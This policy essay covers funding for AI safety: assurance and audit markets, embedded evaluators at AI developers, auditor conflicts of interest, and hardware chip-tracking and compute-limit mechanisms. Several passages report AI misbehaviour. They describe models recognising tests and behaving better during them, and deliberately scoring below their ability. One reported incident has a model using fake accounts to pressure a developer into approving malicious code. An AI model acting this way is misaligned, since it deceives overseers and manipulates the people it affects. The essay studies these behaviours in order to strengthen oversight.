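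Another reader proposed dropping specifications. Ten juries would judge each year's work, one in each of the following ten years, and each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done the most that year to make things go well. Covering ten years of work would cost $1 billion. Later juries would know more about which research had mattered, but researchers would have to guess what jurors would value up to a decade later, and many couldn't afford to wait that long for the money.

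## A domestic industry for testing, certifying and insuring AI

A government that buys only safe AI, or offers a prize for it, needs someone to check that a product meets the standard. Officials can do some of the checking themselves, as the UK AI Security Institute does when it tests advanced models. They can also help private firms build an industry that sells assurance, which means testing, auditing, certifying or insuring an AI system so that others have grounds to trust it. Britain is trying to develop such an industry, partly for safety and partly for the jobs.

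### What assurance firms sell

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it will help a user break into a computer network. An audit compares a company's conduct with a rule or with the company's own promises. A certificate shows customers that a company passed an audit, so they don't have to read the audit themselves. An insurer promises to pay for certain kinds of damage and loses money if it misjudges the risk.

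Companies usually pay to have their own AI tested. A bank might hire an auditor to check its lending model for racial bias, because a biased model could lead to a lawsuit. The bank gets much of the benefit, so this part of the market can grow without help. Testing whether a frontier model could escape human control mainly protects people who are not the developer's customers, so developers will probably buy too little of it.

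Customers also have trouble judging the quality of an audit. If a careful audit costs $200,000, a careless one costs $50,000, and both lead to the same certificate, many companies will choose the careless one and careful auditors will lose business. Auditors that invent better tests also face spillovers, since competitors can copy them.

### Britain's plan

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the country's AI assurance market has more than 524 companies and about 12,500 workers, and that it contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. That is an average of 24 people and £1.9 million per company. The government thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the wider use of AI fall, which would require growth of about 30 percent a year from 2024.

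These totals are a poor measure of frontier model testing because they cover all kinds of assurance, and independent firms account for a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap also cites an earlier government estimate of only 161 UK-based assurance firms, so the industry's measured size depends heavily on how it is defined.

The government found four main obstacles. Buyers can't easily tell which services are good, partly because technical standards are still developing. Assurance firms struggle to hire people who understand machine learning, law and auditing. Clients withhold training data and other information they consider confidential. Auditors and developers have few places to do research together, and firms have little market incentive to invest in new methods.

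To improve quality, officials considered certifying individual auditors, certifying the procedures they use, or accrediting whole firms. They chose to start with individuals because they thought the market was too immature for the other two. A certified procedure can also become outdated. Under an older international scheme for cybersecurity products, certification took six months to a year on average, long enough for a frontier developer to release several models.

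The government promised a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills an auditor needs, and work out what information clients should share. Professional certification would come later. The government also promised an £11 million fund, equal to about 1 percent of the industry's annual output, for new ways to test highly capable AI.

The consortium now exists, and BCS, the professional body for information technology, chairs it, according to *One year on* (2026) by the trade association techUK. techUK leads the industry advisory group. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, also from techUK, names the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute as the main partners for measurement work. Separately, UKAS, the national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international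 standard for managing AI. The fund's first round was due to open in spring 2026. In July, an OECD database entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), still gave the fund's size as £11 million.

Most of this work improves the supply of auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. A solar subsidy also increases supply, but solar manufacturers can sell to anyone who needs electricity. An audit is an add-on, so demand for the audits most relevant to safety may have to come from a law, an insurer or a purchasing rule.

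### American laws on outside auditors

Illinois has created some of that demand. In July 2026 it became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement comes in a second stage, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

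The auditor checks whether developers comply with a law that makes them disclose how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore pass by following a weak plan.

Other states have considered "independent verification organizations," private bodies that a state would approve to assess AI. California's version, Senate Bill 813, became law on September 9, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how organizations can qualify, and developers don't have to use them. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. That gives developers a modest reason to buy an audit. CIO Dive reports that on the same day the governor signed a companion bill creating a state registry of AI auditors.

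Virginia has only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* gave a legislative commission until November 1, 2026 to report on matters such as cost and whether the state could license these bodies. The bill passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026), which promotes the verification model. Connecticut lawmakers voted for a program with up to five approved verifiers, and the bill was awaiting the governor's signature in May, according to Tech Jack Solutions. An August list by the law firm Steptoe (2026) does not include it among enacted laws.

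Lopsided votes suggest that verification bills are easier to pass than most AI regulation, though voting for a study carries little political risk. Auditors would also have reason to defend mandatory audits, since they earn more when the rules require more auditing. Battery makers, by contrast, lobbied for their tax credits but not for stricter pollution limits. Auditors might lobby for useful tests, or for paperwork that adds the most billable hours.

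### What insurers could add

Insurers could create demand for audits without a new law. Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance each year of a $10 million loss from its AI system. An insurer has to charge at least $200,000 a year to break even. If an audit and the resulting repairs cut the chance to 1 percent, the insurer can lower the price by $100,000 a year, so the company has reason to pay for them if together they cost less than that.

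techUK wrote in June 2026 that insurers were already considering a company's assurance practices when they decided on coverage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup that launched in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents, an audit against the standard, and insurance.

This should work best for frequent, moderate losses, such as a customer-service agent that promises refunds its employer doesn't owe. Insurers can learn from past claims how often such mistakes happen and which audits predict them, but they have no record of AI catastrophes. A developer also can't lose more than it owns. If a developer with $10 billion in assets causes $100 billion in damage, it can pay only the first $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to insure the other $90 billion. Neither the developer nor its insurer will pay for testing in proportion to the full damage.

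### Whether evaluation could follow solar's path

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who leads Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI, argued in 2026 that technology can lead to better governance. Regulators can't enforce a limit they can't measure, and a safety practice becomes standard only when it is cheap. For example, satellite images of methane leaks led the European Union to require verified standards for imported fuels. Subsidized milk depots showed that people would buy pasteurized milk. Private investment then lowered its cost, and pasteurization became mandatory.

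Steinhardt thinks AI evaluation could take a similar path. Developers want to know whether their systems work as intended, and customers want reassurance. If rigorous evaluation were cheap enough, market demand and fear of lawsuits would make it routine. But it now takes a lot of skilled labor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, often spends several person-months on one set of tests. It pays people to attempt the same tasks for comparison, runs each model many times, and reads the results to understand why the model succeeded or failed.

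Most customers want simple checks for toxic language, factual errors or legal compliance. Demand for tests of deception or of long, complicated tasks is only beginning. Steinhardt therefore compares work on these harder tests to investment in solar power before the market could support it.

There is little evidence on cost. Steinhardt writes that Transluce's tool for analyzing the behavior of AI agents has become cheaper and better with use, as Wright's law would predict, but gives no prices. Transluce also has an interest in the conclusion. There seems to be no public record of evaluation costs to compare with four decades of solar prices.

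Some parts of an evaluation should get cheaper. Software that searches an agent's records for signs of deception can run on many models, and AI agents can do some of the reading. But judging whether one company's monitoring would catch a dangerous model is custom work, like building a nuclear plant.

The market for full audits of frontier developers is also very small. If ten developers each needed one a year, auditors would have completed 10 after one year and 80 after eight, which is only three doublings. Even if the price fell 20 percent with each doubling, as solar's did, it would have fallen by only about half.

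Meanwhile, the tests have to get harder. By METR's measure, which Steinhardt cites, the length of the tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, task length grows 16-fold in 28 months, and so does the labor per task if people have to complete the same tasks for comparison. With a 20 percent reduction per doubling of experience, evaluators would need more than 12 doublings to cancel that increase.

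Price may not be the main obstacle for frontier developers, because qualified people and access to confidential information are much scarcer than money. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. At 40 hours a week and an assumed $150 an hour, their labor would cost about $165,000. Anthropic spends more than that on operations every two minutes. Cheaper tools would matter more for smaller companies and for the many businesses that build products on other firms' models.

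### Evaluators inside the developers

Outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing at that point is not enough. By then the developer may have used the model internally for months, during which a misaligned model could do serious damage, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't examine, and the model may recognize that it is being tested.

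In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let evaluators work inside the company. The arrangements vary widely:

| Evaluator | Developer | Size or length | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | A team with employee-like access | Assess risks and publish the results |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Attack models, assess their alignment and test safeguards |
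| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Find out whether models try to undermine oversight in training, testing or internal use |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior |

The details come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes METR and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

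OpenAI's program limits each assessor to an agreed scope, which is narrower than the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do it. Apollo won the right to explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work, so readers can judge how much it could see.

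METR's reviews of Anthropic give the best indication so far of what outsiders can learn. For a review published on October 20, 2026, METR had only Anthropic's internal report on the risks of its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

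METR had far more access for its next assessment, published on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers that the redactions mattered, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

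The access did lead to one awkward finding for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR has also influenced what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version and updated its own review to cover the changes.

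A nonprofit that Anthropic chose has seen evidence that an elected committee in Britain has not. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November assessment, and the company declined. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked again on December 4 for a confidential copy by December 11.

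### What a certificate could honestly say

Certifying a frontier model would require testing it, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. During an evaluation by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models did better, but Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether training had improved them or they had noticed the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

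If a tester runs 1,000 trials and sees no dangerous behavior, the true rate is probably below 0.3 percent. (With no failures in *n* trials, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*.) But if the model recognized 900 of the trials as tests and behaved well in them only for that reason, only the other 100 provide real evidence, and the limit rises to 3 percent. The tester can't calculate a limit without knowing how many trials the model recognized.

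Existing tests could support narrower certificates. An auditor can certify under ISO/IEC 42001 that a company has procedures for managing AI. A laboratory can certify that a particular version of a model resisted a listed set of attacks on a given date. Tests of what a model can do are also somewhat more reliable than tests of what it tends to do, although a model could deliberately score below its ability.

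A general certificate of safety would be a stronger claim than METR was willing to make after reading Anthropic's internal report. It would also expire quickly. METR judged the risk low mostly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that could change with a more capable model.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Anthropic says that an independent evaluator should not own shares in the developer or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay its evaluator, Accenture, directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and would prefer money from a common pool or a government, but neither source exists yet. Accenture is too large to depend on this contract, but it may still hesitate to embarrass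 an important business partner.

METR took no payment for its November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR still falls short of the independence the law demands of accountants. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The reviews show that METR will criticize Anthropic in public, but not what it would do if criticism threatened its access.

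Evidence from bond ratings suggests that raters are more lenient when the companies they rate pay them. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until 1974, when it also began to charge issuers. Its ratings then rose to the same level as Moody's. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

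Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

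Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59 percent. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Because the researchers changed several things together, it's unclear exactly how much each contributed.

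The rules for AI auditors are much weaker than the ones that worked in Gujarat. California's law bans any payment that depends on the result of an assessment, but lets the developer choose the assessor and pay it. A developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next year. OpenAI's program includes disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which address the risk that an assessor will go easy on the company in hope of a future job, but OpenAI still chooses the assessors.

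Copying the Gujarat system would be difficult. Random assignment needs many interchangeable auditors, and only a handful of organizations can assess a frontier developer. Rechecking whether a model would deceive its developer is also harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions. One substitute would be to plant a flaw in a model, as Jane Street did for its prize, and see which auditors find it. A government could use the results to decide which auditors qualify, although an auditor that finds planted flaws may still miss natural ones.

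A central fund is the easiest part to copy. At $150 an hour, a team of six working all year would cost about $1.8 million, so placing one at each of ten developers would cost about $18 million, not counting computing. Britain's whole assurance fund is about $15 million. A government could pay for the teams itself or collect the money from developers. However the teams are funded, a developer can decide what they see and end the arrangement at any time unless a law gives them a right of access.

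## Chips that can prove where they are and what they run

An evaluator who works inside a developer sees only what the developer shows them, but the developer's hardware could provide some of the missing evidence. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or around an AI chip that lets someone check or limit the chip's location or use. The simplest could let officials determine roughly where a chip is, and the most ambitious could stop a training run that broke an agreed limit.

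Washington is most interested in the simplest kind, because of smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of these chips to China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and officials have no reliable way to follow it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes one deal in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At the same price per chip, 450,000 chips would be worth about $17 billion.

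### Timing a reply

A location check starts when a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip combines the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back a signed reply that no other chip could produce. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the time between question and reply limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

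A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be in Shenzhen or on a congested network in Malaysia. Officials can clear a chip that replies quickly, but a slow reply only gives them a reason to investigate. The check also works poorly near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so to show it isn't in China, a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city in under a millisecond, including the time needed to sign the reply.

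GPS is more precise than timing a chip's replies to a server, but a smuggler can fool a GPS receiver with false satellite signals. Timing is harder to fake because no reply can travel faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank IAPS, concludes that timing is precise enough to help enforce export controls and that chipmakers could add the check through software alone, at relatively low cost. The weakness is that a smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could load it onto an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer the server while the chip worked in Shenzhen.

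Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compared timing with other ways to locate a chip, including GPS, video inspections and inventory software. Only timing and physical inspections met their requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. However, every scenario came from the same model, and nobody knows how hard smugglers would work to defeat the timing checks. Feldgoise told Tavenner that timing has serious limitations and that inspections would still be useful for following up leads.

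Inspections also have problems. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, stopped selling to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that Megaspeed did not seem to want inspectors to look at "some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from NVIDIA's other customers after that (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

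A location check also can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. On November 16, 2026, the US government issued a rule that stops China from renting large quantities of the chips it can't buy, but a chip rented under a false name would still pass every location check.

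### Seals and signed reports

To learn what a chip is doing, an inspector first needs to know that nobody has altered it. A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened it, like the seal on a medicine bottle, but someone has to check it in person, and it can't show who opened it or what they changed. A tamper-responsive enclosure erases the chip's secret key when it detects an intrusion, so the chip can no longer sign anything. If the alarm was false, the owner loses an expensive chip.

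Once the key is protected, a chip can sign reports about its work. When it loads a program, it computes a fingerprint, a short number that changes with any change to the program. It signs the fingerprint together with a random number from the inspector, who can be sure that the report is fresh and came from a genuine chip. Engineers call this attestation, and leading AI chips already have a basic version.

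A developer could use such reports to prove that its model had passed a test without handing the model over. The chip would run the test and sign a statement that a model with a certain fingerprint got a certain score. A customer could later ask for the fingerprint of the model it was paying for and check that it matched the one in the statement. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* points out that an outsider currently can't be confident that the tested model is the one in use, or that nobody has changed it since the test.

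A signed report is only as reliable as the test it records. If the model behaved well because it recognized the test, the chip would sign a misleading result. A program's fingerprint also means little to an inspector who has never examined the program. And a chip can report only on itself, so an owner could register 10,000 chips and run a forbidden project on another 10,000 next door. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) therefore proposes combining signed reports with tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered the building.

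### Rules inside the hardware

The most ambitious design adds a second processor, which IFP calls a guarantee processor, that can enforce rules as well as report on them. It would sit between the AI chip and its data, inside a tamper-responsive enclosure, and encrypt and authenticate the data passing through. It could block a job that broke a rule. Researchers call the design flexible because the processor's owners could update the rules later.

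One possible rule is a limit on the computing used to train a model. Suppose the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's 2025 law starts to treat a model as a frontier model. An NVIDIA H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training used 40 percent of that capacity, one chip would perform about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year:

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²²

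A developer would need about 8,000 chips for a year, or 32,000 for three months, to reach the limit. No single chip could detect this by counting its own work. The chips would have to attach a signed running total to the model, so that a developer couldn't restart the count by moving the model to another data center.

The amount of computing used to train a model is also an imperfect measure of its danger. As training methods improve, developers can build the same model with fewer operations, so officials would have to keep lowering the limit. IFP hopes the hardware could eventually show that a developer had given a model certain safety training, or had kept data on biological weapons out of it. Those claims are harder to check because someone first has to define them in terms a processor can test.

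| Mechanism | What it can show | What it can't show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Who is using it, or for what | NVIDIA has deployed a version |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Whether someone has opened the hardware | Who did it, or what they changed | Familiar technology, but not standard on AI chips |
| Signed report | Which program a genuine chip ran | Whether the program is safe, or what unregistered chips are doing | Basic versions available |
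| Guarantee processor | That the chip followed an agreed rule | What chips without the processor are doing | Research stage |

### What a government would fund

IFP proposes that a public program spend about $30 million over three years on the guarantee processor and its enclosure. The program could be run like those at DARPA, with several teams competing, or as a temporary nonprofit with a single team. Engineers would build a prototype and show that it worked under realistic conditions, then publish the design so that chipmakers could adapt it. The money is a tenth of the value of the chips in the Russian deal, but it would not cover mass production.

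IFP compares today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers couldn't tell how far a car had traveled and were reluctant to pay for it. AI developers, cloud companies and their customers all have things they would like to prove to each other, but IFP thinks no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to build the technology in time for the data centers going up over the next few years. It still lists the project among those that need people to build them. David Dalrymple, who ran ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, has also promoted the flexible design and presented its principles at a 2025 workshop in Berkeley.

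The proposal appears in IFP's collection *The Launch Sequence*, which also includes *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), on protecting American AI from the most capable governments. The title refers to a security scale that RAND, an American research organization, published in 2024. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the leading cyber powers. Secure chips are one part of level 5. If a model's internal numbers are readable only inside a protected chip, a thief who copies the file gets nothing useful. But a developer would also have to guard against bribed engineers and sabotaged equipment.

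A developer would lose a great deal if someone stole its best model, so it already has reason to pay for some security. Public money is easiest to justify for protection beyond what a careful company would buy for itself.

### The Chip Security Act

Location checks are much closer to becoming law. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). Eight House members from both parties followed with a bill on May 15 (Reuters, *US lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). One of them was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips. His original plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up (Reuters, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*).

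The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within one year, up from 180 days in the original bill (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Commerce Department could accept location checks, periodic audits or other methods. A company's own statement about where its chips are could also count, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Accepting such statements would fall well short of what CSET recommends. Rehman, who has no legal background, notes that regularly scheduled audits give the owner time to hide things, and that nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits.

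Stronger mechanisms would take longer. The department would have two years to study them and up to two more to require them, though it could decide not to require them at all. In mid-November, negotiators were considering adding the Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

Chipmakers' public and private positions seem to differ. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says NVIDIA representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," but never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond when a reporter asked it to confirm this. Trade associations also wanted proof that the checks work "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires them. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, calls this a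 Catch-22, since nobody can test a system worldwide without deploying it. It points out that prototypes already run on H100 chips.

NVIDIA has since supplied some of the proof. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). On November 30, 2026, it said that neoclouds, a newer kind of cloud provider, would have to use the free tool if they were outside the United States (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays and server data (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to prevent theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers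 in smuggling crackdown*).

These tools are strong evidence that tracking is possible, though 100,000 chips is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have moved in two years. The new requirement would apply to a company like Megaspeed, but perhaps not to a buyer that got chips through several resellers and had no contact with NVIDIA. It also leaves the seller to check its own customers. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NVIDIA is appointing a compliance chief who will report to both Huang and the board. McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the Megaspeed affair shows the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies.

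### How secure chips resemble solar panels

Of everything a government might fund for AI safety, secure chips look most like the products subsidized by the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act. Factories make them in large numbers to a standard design, so enclosures and guarantee processors could become cheaper with experience, as solar modules did. Officials could pay for them by the unit. For example, a $100 credit for each chip with a certified enclosure would cost $100 million for a million chips. They could pay more for chips assembled in the United States, as the Act did for solar farms with American-made materials.

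The politics also look promising. Competition with China unites the parties more than climate change did, and the Chip Security Act has had sponsors from both since its first month. The case for domestic jobs is weaker, because American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but factories in other countries make them. A credit might bring some of that manufacturing to the United States, but it would cost much more than the research IFP proposes.

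These chips differ from solar panels most in why people buy them. A solar panel generates electricity for its owner even without a climate law. Most of the demand for chips that report their location has to come from a rule, because the reporting gives honest owners no extra benefit and causes trouble for dishonest ones. A few functions would sell without a rule, since a hospital may want proof that a cloud company can't read its patients' records, and a developer wants to protect its model from theft.

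The same difference determines who defends the policy. Battery makers lobbied for the credits that paid them. The trade group for American chipmakers has opposed the Act. A subsidy would cover the cost of a tracking feature but not any sales lost to better enforcement. Companies that sell the checks, such as GeoComply, have more to gain. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* (2026) urged Congress to pass the Act. These companies form a small industry compared with NVIDIA, and the basic location check may never support a large one because NVIDIA already gives its version away.

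### Tools for slowing down

Some AI employees want tools that do more than catch smugglers. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government that slowed its own developers would want evidence that rival countries were slowing theirs.

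Rehman wants the Commerce Department to record where every exported chip is and who uses it, partly so that inspectors could use the records to verify a future treaty. The current text makes the records optional. Location checks would provide an inventory at best, so inspectors would still need signed reports or guarantee processors to find out whether the chips were training a new model.

The device Delaney proposed would only partly limit automated research. It would let a data center run finished models but not train new ones, so an AI agent couldn't train a model to test an idea, but it could still write code, solve mathematical problems and plan experiments for later. An agreement to pace automated research might therefore have to limit how many agents a developer runs, and the hardware would have to distinguish an agent doing research from one answering customers' emails. Signed reports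 could help only if developers agreed to let inspectors examine the programs.

Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. China makes some of its own AI chips, which American mechanisms would not cover. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft that Cankaya published to invite corrections, sketches a system that rival states could add to existing data centers. Each government could examine a device attached to the outside of a chip, or build its own device, without trusting the company that made the chip.

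### Privacy, distrust and old chips

How much privacy an owner gives up depends on the mechanism. A timing check reveals roughly how far away a chip is, but not what it is running. Temperature and power data, which cloud companies already collect from their chips, may reveal more. IFP's design would keep models and training data on the owner's premises and send out only a signed conclusion. The flexible version raises a different worry, since whoever controls the updates could change the rules for millions of chips at once. A treaty could require several governments to sign each update, which would make abuse harder but urgent repairs slower.

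Foreign buyers have some reason to be suspicious. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chips had a backdoor, and NVIDIA said publicly that its chips had none. A visible feature with a published design should worry buyers less than a hidden tracker, which is partly why IFP argues for open designs. The November rules require a license to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A reliable check could give officials a reason to approve more licenses, and some customers may prefer a tracked chip to a long wait. Buyers who fear a sudden change in American policy might still choose Chinese chips.

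The same features could help an attacker. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials recover the key. A researcher soon found a way around the recovery system, and few people bought the chip. A mechanism that can switch off a data center would be a much more valuable target. Location checks carry less of this risk because the chip only has to sign a reply. The House committee's bill calls for verification but doesn't include Foster's idea of blocking unlicensed chips as a basic requirement. For guarantee processors, IFP proposes letting independent experts attack the design before anyone relies on it, which can find many flaws but can't prove that none remain.

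New hardware also takes years to spread. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, today's chips would still provide an eighth of it after three years, which might be enough for a determined government. If the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips were all as fast as an H100, they could perform more than 50 training runs of 10²⁶ operations in a year, and a tenth of them could perform five.

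Some checks don't need new chips. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* collects methods that governments could have in place in about a year. Owners could install a software location check on chips they already have, and Cankaya's devices would go further and monitor what older chips do. But the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to install either, so officials would still have to find data centers with smuggled chips in other ways, such as through informants.

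## Paying, taxing or restricting: what the cases share and where they differ

Secure chips are the last item on the list of things a government might fund for AI safety. The table shows how each item does on the four tests applied to solar panels.

| | Replaces something riskier? | Gets cheaper with use? | Can officials recognize it? | Likely defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | Yes, coal and gas power | Yes | Yes, by the watt | Manufacturers and installers, with mixed success |
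| Better alignment methods | Only a worse version of the same model | Probably | Rarely | Frontier developers |
| Scientist AI | Perhaps, in research | Unknown | Not yet | LawZero and its backers |
| Software rewritten in Rust | Yes, flawed software, but not risky AI | Yes, as AI gets cheaper | Mostly, by testing it | Few, because the benefit is spread thinly |
| Tax credit for safety research | No | No clear reason why it would | Rarely | Frontier developers |
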